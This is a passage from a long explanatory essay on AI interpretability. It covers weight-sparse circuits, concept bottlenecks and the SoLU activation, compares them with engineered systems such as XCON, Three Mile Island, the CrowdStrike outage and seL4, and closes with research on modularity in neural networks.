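A programmer could write the same procedure in a few lines. Here, people can understand a whole circuit, though not the whole model. The circuit's parts have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the model uses only nine of them to close strings. Some of the circuit's nodes also respond to other things in other kinds of code.

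### A failure predicted from the circuit

Gao and colleagues used the circuit for closing lists to test their understanding. In Python, a list inside another list needs two closing brackets, so the model has to track how deeply the list is nested. It detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the tokens so far, and writes two closing brackets if the average is above a threshold.

An average is a poor way to count brackets, because one opening bracket in 10 tokens gives the same average, 0.1, as two in 20. A long enough nested list should therefore look like a flat one. When the researchers tested the complete model on long lists, it did close nested lists with one bracket instead of two. When they put a comment with unmatched opening brackets in front of a flat list, the model closed the list with two brackets.

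The long lists also fooled dense models of similar ability, so understanding a readable model had revealed a weakness in models that nobody had interpreted. This is a good example of question-level comprehension, because the researchers correctly predicted what the model would do in a situation they had not used to build their account.

But the researchers chose these three circuits because they looked simple, and interpreting each one by hand took about a day. The main channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and some components left out of the simplified account have another 1,217. The researchers think this circuit would be hard to trace without already knowing which task to look for.

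### Doubts about the circuits

A small circuit can do a task without showing how the complete model does it. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained similar models on children's stories and again found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits. Drori then used the search program to look for a circuit that did an absurd task. After a phrase such as "when leo went to the woods", the circuit had to produce "is" for a male name and "when" for a female one. The program found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, although the model had no reason to learn this rule. A circuit for the sensible task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10 nodes.

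Another test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The pronoun should match the first name. But in the examples the program used for its search, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. Many of the circuits did that, and failed when both names had the same gender. The complete model was right 81% of the time on those sentences, so it must have been using a different method.

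Drori blames the search program and draws no conclusion about sparse training. Drori's version also set unused parts to zero instead of their average, which produced smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. The bracket experiment is stronger evidence than a small circuit alone, because the predicted failure appeared in the complete model.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided the problem by studying one weight at a time. An AI model looked at where removing a weight changed the predictions, and wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "the token is 'import' or 'from'". The researchers then removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied. A good rule should undo at least 75% of the damage, and restoring the weight only where the rule doesn't apply should undo at most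 25%. These are the shares of nonzero weights that passed:

| Model | Passed on one fresh sample of text | Passed a stricter test on ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps. In the most readable model, 15% of the nonzero weights passed the stricter test, almost 40 times the figure for Pythia. But the other 85% failed. Some of them may have a clear role that the rules couldn't express, since these were short programs that mostly looked at one or two neighbouring tokens. A successful rule also describes only when a weight matters, so someone would still have to work out what the weight computes.

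### Size and cost

Setting more of a model's weights to zero, without changing its size, makes it easier to understand but worse at predicting code. Making the model larger improves that trade-off. When Gao and colleagues enlarged a model but kept the same number of nonzero weights, it became both more capable and easier to understand, because each neuron had fewer connections and training could select them from a larger set. This is evidence that a more capable model doesn't always have to be harder to understand.

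The improvement has not extended to large models. Gao and colleagues could not keep their models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, far short of a general-purpose model with hundreds of billions of parameters. Barez and colleagues still described doing so as a challenge in November 2026. Later work has not closed the gap. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) describes weight-sparse models kept small enough for researchers to extract circuits from them repeatedly. In its main comparison with a dense model, 75% of the sparse model's weights were zero, a much lower share than in OpenAI's sparsest models.

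Cost is the other obstacle. Gao and colleagues report that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. If a dense model cost $100 million to train, a sparse equivalent would cost $10 billion to $100 billion. The researchers think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

Much of the penalty comes from hardware. AI chips are fast because they multiply large solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. Nvidia's widely used H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on solid blocks but only about 60 trillion on its more flexible circuits. So the 100 to 1,000 figure doesn't measure how much complexity the task needs. Better methods and chips could reduce the penalty, though the researchers argue that even purpose-built hardware could not remove it, because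 wiring for arbitrary connections takes up space on a chip.

The researchers propose uses for the method that need less computing power. One is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with *bridges* that translate between the two models' activations. In one test, they changed the sparse model's quotation-mark signal and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to use the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second test. A bridged model could also cover only a narrow subject, such as when a model refuses requests, which would be enough for some important questions. The researchers would also like to build readable models as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and look for the same patterns in stronger models.

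We may be able to answer some of these questions without special training. Arora and colleagues found the 100 or so neurons for choosing between "has" and "have" in an ordinary dense model. Sparse training also may not make everything readable. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that capable models may do complex tasks "in ways that fundamentally defy simple description", which is close to the argument that capable AI is inevitably incomprehensible.

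### Concept bottlenecks

Another approach leaves most of the network unchanged but bases its decisions on a layer that people can read. In a *concept bottleneck model*, the first part of the network scores a list of concepts that people have chosen, and the second part, which can be as simple as a weighted sum, computes a decision from those scores. A lender's model might take an applicant's letters and bank statements and score "steady income" and "recent missed payments". If a loan officer sees that the score for missed payments is wrong, the officer can correct it and see whether the decision changes.

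In 2020 Pang Wei Koh and colleagues trained models of this kind to grade arthritis from X-rays of knees and to identify 200 species of bird. The models graded knees about as well as ordinary networks. On birds, their error rates were about 20% to 24%, depending on the training method, compared with about 17% for an ordinary network. Doctors already have a short list of signs of arthritis, which may be why requiring the model to use such a list reduced its accuracy so little on knees.

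Nobody has a complete list of the concepts needed to write ordinary text, so language models built around labelled concepts also leave room for what the labels miss. Chung-En Sun and colleagues (2024) built chatbots with a layer of labelled concepts and an unlabelled layer beside it, and used extra training to keep the labelled concepts out of the unlabelled layer. Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that the startup Guide Labs released in 2026, has about 33,000 labelled concepts, about 100,000 more that it learned during training, and a remainder for whatever the concepts miss.

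The bottleneck explains the last step of a decision better than the earlier ones. The network that decides whether an applicant has a "steady income" can be as hard to understand as any other. The scores can also contain information that their labels don't describe. A bird model might give "grey wings" a score of 0.81 for one species and 0.84 for another, and the second part of the network could use the difference to tell the species apart. A person who read both scores as "grey wings" would miss this.

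### Complexity that moves out of sight

Researchers at Anthropic ran into a similar problem in 2022, when they tried to make neurons easier to interpret. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the fixed function that turns a neuron's input into its activation. The new function, SoLU, makes the neurons in a layer compete:

SoLU(**x**) = **x** × softmax(**x**)

Softmax turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1, with much larger shares for the larger numbers. When each neuron's input is multiplied by its share, inputs of (4, 0, 0, 0) stay at about (4, 0, 0, 0), so a feature that uses a single neuron is almost unchanged. Inputs of (1, 1, 1, 1) become (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), so a feature spread over many neurons shrinks. Training therefore favors giving each feature its own neuron, which discourages superposition.

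In blinded tests, people could quickly find a clear explanation for 60% of neurons in SoLU models, compared with 35% in ordinary ones, although the gain was smaller in the largest models. But SoLU alone made models perform as if they were 30% to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding LayerNorm, a standard step that rescales a layer's activations to a common size.

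The researchers suspected that LayerNorm had undone part of the constraint. When all the activations in a layer are small, LayerNorm enlarges them, so features that SoLU has shrunk can regain their influence. Superposition, they wrote, may have been "smuggled through in smaller activations". Someone who studied the neurons before the rescaling would see many clear ones and could easily overlook the features hidden in the small values. The researchers still considered SoLU a net improvement because it increased the number of neurons they could understand.

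*interpretability isn't free*, a post on LessWrong, takes this as a hint that part of the problem can't be solved. The experiment gives that idea some support, since performance fell when SoLU suppressed the spread-out features and recovered when LayerNorm could restore them. But the researchers first added LayerNorm because they expected it to improve training, and better training may explain some of the recovery. The experiment also tested only one mild constraint, which shrinks activations without removing them.

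A stricter constraint prevents this. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained small language models on children's stories and let only the eight strongest neurons in each layer fire on any token. All the others were exactly zero, so LayerNorm had nothing to enlarge. In a detection test like Goodfire's, an AI model using written descriptions of the neurons was right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for the neurons of an ordinary model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. In 14 of 15 examples, 50 or fewer neurons could reproduce almost all of the model's confidence in its next word, and the median was 12.

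The readable model needed 8,192 neurons in each layer to reach the same loss as an ordinary model with 1,024. The number needed grew slowly as the constraint tightened. Korznikov and colleagues estimate that cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 requires layers only about 2.3 times as wide. If that held for large models, making neurons readable would take far fewer resources than making connections readable, as OpenAI did, but the largest models in the study had only five layers and a vocabulary suited to young children. The constraint also applies only to neurons, so some of the complexity could still move into attention.

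The researchers then trained a smaller dense layer to imitate one of the readable layers. Each neuron in the dense layer mixed the roles of about 150 neurons from the readable layer. In this case, compression made the neurons hard to understand, since the same work had been readable in the larger layer.

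## What large engineered systems show

No engineer understands all of a passenger jet or a large operating system. Engineers can rarely make such systems simple, so they divide them into parts that each person can work on while ignoring almost everything else.

### Watchmakers, rooms and safes

The American social scientist Herbert Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, gave the classic account of why so many complex systems are built from smaller parts. He describes two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Whenever one of them stops to answer the phone, the unfinished piece he is working on falls apart. Tempus builds each watch in one go, so a call can undo hours of work. Hora builds stable pieces of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger piece, and joins ten of the larger pieces into a watch, so he has to put back a few parts at most after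 a call.

Suppose that the chance of a call is *p* for each part added. To finish a piece with *n* parts, a watchmaker has to add, on average,

((1 − *p*)⁻ⁿ − 1) / *p*

parts, including those that fall off again. If *p* is 1%, Tempus has to add about 2.3 million parts per watch. Hora has to finish 111 pieces of ten parts, which takes about 10.6 additions each, or about 1,170 in all. At ten seconds per part, Hora needs a little over three hours and Tempus needs 268 days without sleep. Tempus is therefore about 2,000 times slower. Simon's own estimate was about 4,000, because it charged Hora only five parts per attempt, which is the cost of an interrupted one, when most attempts succeed and take ten.

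This calculation about assembly suggests that things which evolve or grow in stages will tend to have stable parts within parts, because the alternatives take too long to appear. It gives no reason to expect such parts in a neural network, because training adjusts all the parameters together in small steps, and engineers can resume an interrupted run from a saved copy.

Explaining how people can understand a complex system, and not only how it can be assembled, takes a second idea called *near-decomposability*. It means that parts interact strongly within a group and weakly between groups. Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good insulation between rooms, and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within a room even out in a few hours, while the rooms take days. After the first few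 hours, one thermometer per room is enough to predict how the whole building will change. Each room behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run it is affected only by their average temperatures.

People can therefore study one room in detail and treat the rest of the building as a few numbers. A system of 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs that might interact, but 4,995 if parts interact only within Hora's groups of ten and each finished group then counts as a single part in a larger group of ten.

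Another of Simon's examples shows how much it helps to test parts separately. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, so a burglar who tries combinations at random needs about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar needs only about 500. A mechanic who can test a fuel pump on its own has the same advantage.

Simon argues that most things are only weakly connected to most other things, but he also considers another explanation for why the systems we know are so often nearly decomposable. We might largely fail to observe or understand complex systems without this structure, because working out their behaviour would exceed our memory and powers of calculation. A large network could be such a system if the many small contributions to its answers cannot be summarised by a quantity like a room's average temperature.

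### Parnas's secrets

Engineers can deliberately design a system so that its parts are only weakly connected. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), the computer scientist David Parnas compared two designs for a small indexing program. The program takes lines of text, produces every rotation of each line ("the cat sat", "cat sat the", "sat the cat") and sorts the results alphabetically, so that a reader can look up a line by any of its words.

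The first design follows the order of the work, with separate modules to read, rotate, sort and print the lines. Most programmers of the time would have divided the job this way. But every module depends on how the lines are laid out in memory, so a programmer who changes the layout has to change every module. In the second design, a separate module stores the lines, and the others use it to get, say, the third letter of the second word of line 7. Only the storage module contains the layout. Parnas called this *information hiding*. Each module hides one design decision from the rest, preferably one that is likely to change.

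Parnas judged that people could understand the first design only as a whole, because the reasons for how one module works depend on the others, while they could study the second one module at a time. No experiment tested this subjective judgement, although decades of programming practice have largely followed it. Both programs compute the same function, with the same Kolmogorov complexity, so the difference in how easy they are to understand comes entirely from where the programmer put the boundaries between modules.

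### XCON

If the demands of the world make capable systems opaque, this should be true even of AI that people wrote by hand. XCON, originally called R1, is a good test because it was large, commercially important and in use for years. Digital Equipment Corporation, then one of the biggest computer makers, let customers choose the components of their machines, and most of the resulting systems were one of a kind. McDermott's *The Formative Years* describes how the program took a customer's order, added whatever was missing, and drew diagrams of how the 90 or so components fitted together. Earlier attempts to write an ordinary program for the job had failed.

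John McDermott, of Carnegie Mellon University, wrote R1/XCon's knowledge as separate if-then rules. Digital began using the program regularly in January 1980, and by 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95% to 98% accuracy, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*.

XCON also kept growing from the 772 rules it had in 1980. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, report that it had 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year, or about 12 per working day. They found that XCON still performed satisfactorily but was becoming increasingly hard to change. By September 1988 it had 10,129 rules.

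A single rule was understandable. University of Auckland's *Configuring the Computer System* translates one into approximate English. The rule determines whether a certain kind of disk drive can go into a cabinet, and each of its 14 conditions makes sense to someone who knows the hardware. But at least five of them exist only to delay the rule. One delays it until other rules have dealt with every disk of another type, and another until no free disk space remains in a different kind of cabinet. A maintainer who edited the rules for those other disks could therefore change when this rule applied, without editing it or knowing that it existed. In *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, Yen, Juang and MacGregor trace the general problem to rules whose function nobody has clearly specified.

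Digital responded by rewriting XCON in a new language called RIME, short for "R1's Implicit Made Explicit". Programmers now had to state which subtask and step each rule belonged to, which the old rules had expressed only through their conditions. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993), in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, explain that Digital's product knowledge had become too complex for one person to maintain, and that dividing the rules into modules let maintainers specialise. The company thus gained a collective understanding of a system that individuals no longer understood in full.

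It is less clear how much easier maintenance became, because Soloway and colleagues assessed the new version's potential while Digital was still writing it. Digital's products also kept changing, whatever language the rules were written in, and those changes were why so many rules needed rewriting.

Like XCON's maintainers, Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal used modules. Their 1987 paper, *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support*, describes a rule base that turned astronomers' proposals into scheduling instructions. They divided it to minimise what a maintainer had to know.

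Wright and colleagues took a different approach at the American telephone company AT&T, where some products changed almost as fast as Digital's and one came in perhaps 100,000 or more configurations. Their system stored facts about which parts fit together and left the order of the work to other software. For example, two kinds of circuit pack share seven slots on a shelf, so one entry limits the first kind to seven minus the number of the second. The software flagged many contradictions between entries. With a little help, engineers and business staff who knew the products could read and correct the entries.

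This is the developers' assessment of their own system, and they don't compare its size with XCON's. Still, they faced the same kind of demand, changing at nearly the same rate, and produced knowledge that the relevant experts could read. XCON became hard to understand partly because of how its developers had written its knowledge down. But neither company could have made the number of facts small, and XCON grew too large for any one person to maintain, even though its task was far narrower than a chatbot's.

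### Normal accidents

Dividing a system into modules helps only if the parts interact as engineers planned. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that the parts of some technologies cannot be relied on to do so, and that serious accidents in those technologies are therefore inevitable.

Perrow's argument depends on two properties of systems. A system has *interactive complexity* if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators can't readily see. It has *tight coupling* if trouble in one part spreads quickly to others, leaving little time or slack to stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a crisis in the chemistry department rarely stops the historians from teaching. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled.

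Perrow's main example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. The pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but workers had left the valves on their pipes closed after maintenance. Pressure rose in the reactor, and a relief valve opened as intended and then stuck open. A light in the control room suggested the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the signal to close had been sent. The operators thought the reactor held too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Engineers had planned for a failed pump and for a stuck valve, but not for this combination, which the operators had minutes to work out from misleading instruments.

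Perrow argued that adding safety devices doesn't necessarily help, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest. The two properties also require conflicting kinds of management, since tight coupling needs strict procedures set from the top and interactive complexity needs people on the spot who can improvise.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found organisations that seemed to meet both demands. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts described flight operations on American aircraft carriers, where jets land in quick succession on a short, crowded deck and much of the young crew changes every year. The crews train constantly, several people check the same thing, and even the most junior sailor on deck has a duty to halt operations if they see a danger. Routine work follows the hierarchy,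 but in an emergency authority passes to whoever knows most about the problem.

A good safety record can also be due to luck. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using the history of American nuclear weapons, which included no accidental detonation. He found a series of near misses behind that record and concluded that the history fitted Perrow's theory better than the Berkeley group's.

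Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and her colleagues argue in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009) that both sides confuse reliability with safety. NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999, most likely because the jolt of its legs unfolding produced a brief signal that the software treated as touchdown, shutting off the engines while the craft was still in the air. Yet the sensors and the software had both worked as their designers specified. The paper also argues that Perrow considered few remedies besides redundancy, although engineers can also design systems with less complexity and coupling, and limit how their components interact.

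If Leveson is right, when nobody can manage a system intellectually, it is often because somebody chose to build it that way. Perrow's pessimism is still partly justified, because engineers can only set limits on interactions they anticipate. But his theory concerns what operators can work out in time. It allows that investigators can explain an accident afterward, as a presidential commission had done in detail for Three Mile Island by October 1979.

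### The CrowdStrike failure

A software failure in 2024 was also easier to explain than to foresee. On 19 July the American security company CrowdStrike sent an update to Windows computers around the world, and about 8.5 million of them crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the affected machines still had to be repaired by hand.

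The company published its full analysis on 6 August, 18 days later. The causes fit in a short list:

1. In February, CrowdStrike had introduced a new type of detection rule. The definition gave each rule 21 input values to work with, but the code that supplied them provided only 20.
2. The mismatch did no harm for months, because every rule of this type ignored the 21st value.
3. A program that checked rules before release also assumed that there were 21 values, so it found nothing wrong.
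4. One of the rules sent out on 19 July was the first to use the 21st value. The software looked for it beyond the end of the list, in memory that it should not have read. Because the software ran in the innermost layer of Windows, this crashed the whole computer.

The failure fits the pattern Perrow described. Several flaws that were harmless on their own combined, and the update reached millions of machines almost at once. As part of its response, CrowdStrike now releases such updates in stages, which loosens the coupling.

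Nobody at the company had this explanation in time to prevent the crash. The investigators had a much easier task, because they knew which machines had failed, when, and at which instruction. They could trace one path back from the failure instead of checking every path that might lead to one. So a failure that surprised everyone is poor evidence that the system is incomprehensible. But being able to explain failures afterwards is little comfort if the next one could be catastrophic.

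### The price of assurance

Engineers can rule out whole classes of failure in advance by proving that a program does what its specification requires. The best-known example is seL4, a *kernel*, the core of an operating system that controls what every other program can reach. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), Gerwin Klein and colleagues report the size of the job:

| | |
|---|---|
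| Kernel code in the language C | about 8,700 lines |
| Machine-checked proof | about 200,000 lines |
| Effort to design and write the kernel | about 2 person-years |
| Effort on the proof, including new tools | about 20 person-years |

The proof took about 23 lines for each line of code. Nine of the 20 person-years went into tools and methods that later projects could reuse, and the other 11 went into the proof itself. Earlier testing had found 16 bugs in the C code, and the proof work then found 144.

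From the start, the team made the kernel easier to verify by keeping it small, writing a prototype in a language suited to proof, and avoiding features of C that are hard to reason about. Even so, the 2009 proof assumed that the hardware, the compiler and some low-level code worked correctly. It also showed only that the kernel matched its specification, which was about 4,900 lines long. Someone has to understand those lines to know what the proof guarantees.

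Certainty took far more work than an understanding good enough for most purposes, as it did with the networks that pick the largest of four numbers. That work may be getting easier now that AI systems write long machine-checked proofs in mathematics. But a proof needs a precise statement to prove. Klein and colleagues could write down what a kernel should do, while nobody knows how to do that for "give a good answer to any question".

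### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

All the systems discussed so far came with a written design. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested how an investigator fares without one. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers that has about 3,500 transistors. Kording is also one of the two researchers who proposed understanding networks through the code that trains them.

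"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" used a detailed simulation of a chip, which provided a complete wiring diagram and a recording of every transistor at every moment. Neuroscientists have no comparable record of a brain. The paper treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours".

In one experiment, researchers disabled each transistor in a microprocessor in turn and checked whether video games still started. Some transistors were essential to only one game. Each of these helps carry out a general function, such as adding two digits, that only that game happened to need in the test. A neuroscientist with a similar result might wrongly conclude that the transistors essential only to Donkey Kong were specialised for playing it.

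Other methods were also misleading. The activity of some transistors closely tracked the brightness of the latest dot on the screen, but this is little help in working out what those transistors are for. A method for finding the main patterns in the recordings did pick out the chip's clock and the signals for reading and writing memory. But the analyses did not recover the organisation taught in textbooks, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and carries it out using its registers and arithmetic unit.

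Humans can understand the 6502 chip. A team of enthusiasts had reconstructed its circuits from photographs, and the simulation came from that work. So when methods of analysis fail on a system, the methods may be at fault. Researchers can also find the parts that matter for one behaviour without knowing what each part does, as with the 200 or so neurons that control the choice between "has" and "have" in a language model.

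Jonas and Kording made the problem harder by using only three games. An engineer studying an unknown chip would write tiny programs, perhaps one that adds 2 and 2, and watch what changed when one 2 became a 3. Researchers who study networks can also make a small change and watch its effect, as they did when they replaced the representation of Texas with that of California inside Claude 3.5 Haiku.

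### Code that nobody has read

In 2026, software began to resemble trained networks in that the people responsible for it had not written it. Jarred Sumner describes an extreme case in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026). Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, consisted of about 535,000 lines in the language Zig. Claude translated it into another language, Rust, in 11 days, with one engineer supervising.

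That is nearly 49,000 lines a day. A careful reviewer reading 400 lines an hour would need more than 1,300 hours, or about eight months of full-time work, to read all 535,000 lines. Proving them correct at seL4's rate would take more than 1,200 person-years.

A translation is a favourable case, since the old program defines what the new one should do and engineers can run the two side by side. The result is also ordinary code, with names, functions and modules, so anyone who needs to know how Bun opens a file can find the relevant lines and read them. Code like this is not yet understood, but it is comprehensible, since its owners can come to understand it by spending the time.

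Understanding code can take a lot of time even when people wrote it. In *Measuring Program Comprehension* (2018), Xin Xia and colleagues tracked 78 professional developers and found that they spent about 58% of their working time trying to understand programs.

Reading a program and its documentation may also not be enough to understand it. The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that programmers carry a theory of their program in their heads, including why each part is as it is, and that documents can't fully replace it. He described a team that took over another group's compiler, a program that translates code into a form a machine can run. The new team had the full text, extensive documentation and advice from the original authors. Even so, the original authors saw at once that several of the team's proposed extensions ignored facilities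 the compiler already had and would have ruined its structure. If AI writes a program, there may be no human authors to ask, and someone would have to test the model's explanations of it.

A randomised experiment suggests that people also learn less about code when AI helps them produce it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic asked 52 developers, most of them fairly junior, to complete short tasks with a programming library that was new to them. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz about the library afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. The group with AI finished only slightly faster, and the difference could easily have been due to chance.

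The participants with AI who did well on the quiz tended to be those who had asked the assistant to explain things. The groups were too small to prove that asking improved their scores, and a short exercise can't establish what happens in a team that maintains the same program for years. But the experiment suggests that people can lose their understanding of a readable system because it works and they are busy, a risk that doesn't depend on how complex the world is.

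### Where the comparison with networks breaks down

Large engineered systems weaken the third step of the argument for inevitability, that anything complex enough exceeds human understanding. Groups of people have kept control of systems far too complex for any one member to understand. In nearly every case, though, they or their predecessors had chosen how to divide the system into parts before anyone had to understand those parts.

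A trained network has no such boundaries. It has an architecture of layers and attention heads, but training can spread one job across many of them or fit several jobs into one. Nothing in training enforces information hiding, in Parnas's sense, so other parts of the network can come to depend on one part's internal details if that lowers the loss.

A network also lacks a record of what anyone intended. CrowdStrike's investigators could recognise the cause of the crash because one piece of code was written for 21 values and another supplied 20, and they could not both be right. An investigator who finds that a lender's network gives an applicant's postcode a weight of 0.37 has no intended value to compare it with, because the number came from training. The investigator can judge the weight only from evidence of how it affects applicants.

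The effects of a repair are also easier to predict in conventional software than in a neural network. CrowdStrike could supply the missing value, add a check on the length of the list, and expect the rest of the program to work as before. Changing a network's parameters to correct one kind of refusal may alter its answers to questions that nobody thought to test.

In other ways, investigators of neural networks are better off than the people who studied Three Mile Island, who couldn't melt a second reactor to find out whether the light or the valves mattered more. With a copy of the lender's network, investigators can replay the same refusal a million times, change one entry in the application or one neuron on each run, and record every number in the calculation. This harms no applicant, and a hundred teams can work on identical copies. Researchers can do nothing like this with brains, and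 even Jonas and Kording's simulated chip was slower and more awkward to work with than many small networks are.

This advantage shrinks once a model acts in the world. An AI agent that sends messages, buys things and deals with other agents becomes part of a larger system. Investigators can replay the model but not the responses of the people and companies it dealt with. Perrow's two properties then apply to the larger system, even if people understand the model well.

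Copies and replays make experiments easy to run, but they don't divide a large system into manageable parts. Digital could reorganise XCON because people had written every rule for a reason that their colleagues could still work out. Researchers have to discover such divisions in a trained network, or engineers have to impose them when they build it.

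## Building AI from modules

### Whether ordinary training produces modules

Engineers would have less to impose if training already divided networks into modules. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for such divisions in image-recognition networks. They treated each network as a web of neurons, in which the strength of a connection is the size of its weight, positive or negative. A clustering program split the neurons into 12 groups, and the researchers scored the split with the *normalized cut*:

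n-cut = Σ (strength of the connections that leave group *i*) / (strength of all the connections of neurons in group *i*)

If 30% of a group's connection strength leads outside the group, that group adds 0.3 to the score. Twelve completely separate groups would score 0. Twelve equal groups chosen at random would score about 11, because eleven twelfths of each group's connections would lead outside it. The researchers' simplest networks scored 10.2 to 10.4 before training.

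Training usually lowered the score. But a few very strong weights can lower it wherever they are, so the researchers also compared each network with 50 copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer. Networks often scored lower than all 50 copies if the researchers had trained them with some neurons randomly switched off or had removed their weakest connections. Mid-sized image networks mostly did not score distinctly lower than their shuffled copies, but six well-known larger ones reliably scored lower than 99 out of 100 copies.

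The task mattered too. Some networks had to add two digits shown side by side, a task that lets separate groups of neurons handle each digit. These networks differed more from their shuffled copies than did networks that had to name a single digit from two examples of it.

Even so, an earlier version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), calls the trained networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) adds that modularity in graph theory differs in important ways from modularity in engineering. For example, a tightly connected group of neurons may do several unrelated jobs.

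A search for groups of neurons can also miss modules that exist. Suppose one neuron in a lender's network carries an applicant's income plus debts, and another carries income minus debts. Switching off either neuron damages the network's information about both income and debts, so neither looks specialised. But the sum of the two activations depends only on income, and the difference depends only on debts.

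In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) searched for combinations like these. They trained small networks on 11 simple tasks, then tried to disable either of two tasks without harming the other. In one network, they could not do this well by removing any set of neurons. Removing the neurons most specialised for each task scored 0.00 on an index of how selective the damage was, while removing combinations of neurons scored up to 0.47. A network with clearly specialised neurons scored 0.59 to 0.73.

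Saha and colleagues report a similar separation between grammar and meaning in language models, where they mainly measured whether sentences with the same meaning, or the same grammar, ended up close together. This is weaker evidence than selective damage. Their method also requires someone to first choose two functions to separate, so it can't list a network's modules.

### Splitting the weights into mechanisms

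*Parameter decomposition* tries to produce such a list without being told what to look for. It splits a network's weights into pieces that add up to the original, with only a few needed for any one input. Dan Braun and colleagues introduced the first version in 2025, but it needed too much computation and was sensitive to its settings. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made it cheaper and more robust. The newest version, from Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, works like this:

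1. The method writes each weight matrix *W* as a sum of simple pieces, *W* ≈ Σ **u**ᵢ**v**ᵢᵀ. Piece *i* measures how strongly the pattern **v**ᵢ is present in the incoming activations, and adds the pattern **u**ᵢ to the output in proportion.
2. A second network estimates how necessary each piece is for each token, from 0 to 1.
3. Training adjusts the pieces and the estimates so that each token needs few pieces and each piece is needed rarely.
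4. Another program searches for the most damaging way to remove pieces that the estimates call unnecessary. Training then reduces the damage.

The fourth step accounts for pieces that cancel each other out. If one piece adds 5 to a number and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the result. The method therefore has to count both as necessary, even though under a simpler test they would seem unnecessary.

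The largest complete model the method has handled so far is a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The researchers left out the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back, and split the other 24 matrices into about 10,000 pieces that the model uses. The average token needs 205 of them. At five seconds each, someone could read descriptions of all 205 in about 17 minutes. Google's largest Gemma 3 model has about 400 times as many parameters, and nobody has measured how many pieces it would need.

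With all its pieces in place, the decomposed model had a loss of 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. When the researchers kept only the pieces estimated to be necessary, the loss rose to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The decomposition was somewhat robust to 20 rounds of searching for damaging removals, but not at all robust to 160.

The pieces are still useful. Bushnaq and colleagues used them to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions. They also found that pieces in the attention layers typically span several attention heads, so a network's computation doesn't necessarily divide along the lines engineers built into it. But the pieces aren't modules in Parnas's sense, because pieces in different layers pass information through the same running total, and a change to one can affect many that come later.

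### Training modules in

Engineers can also change training to encourage modules. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, give every neuron a position in space and make long connections expensive, much as the length of nerve fibres imposes a cost on a brain. Training minimises

loss = prediction loss + λ Σ *d* × |*w*|

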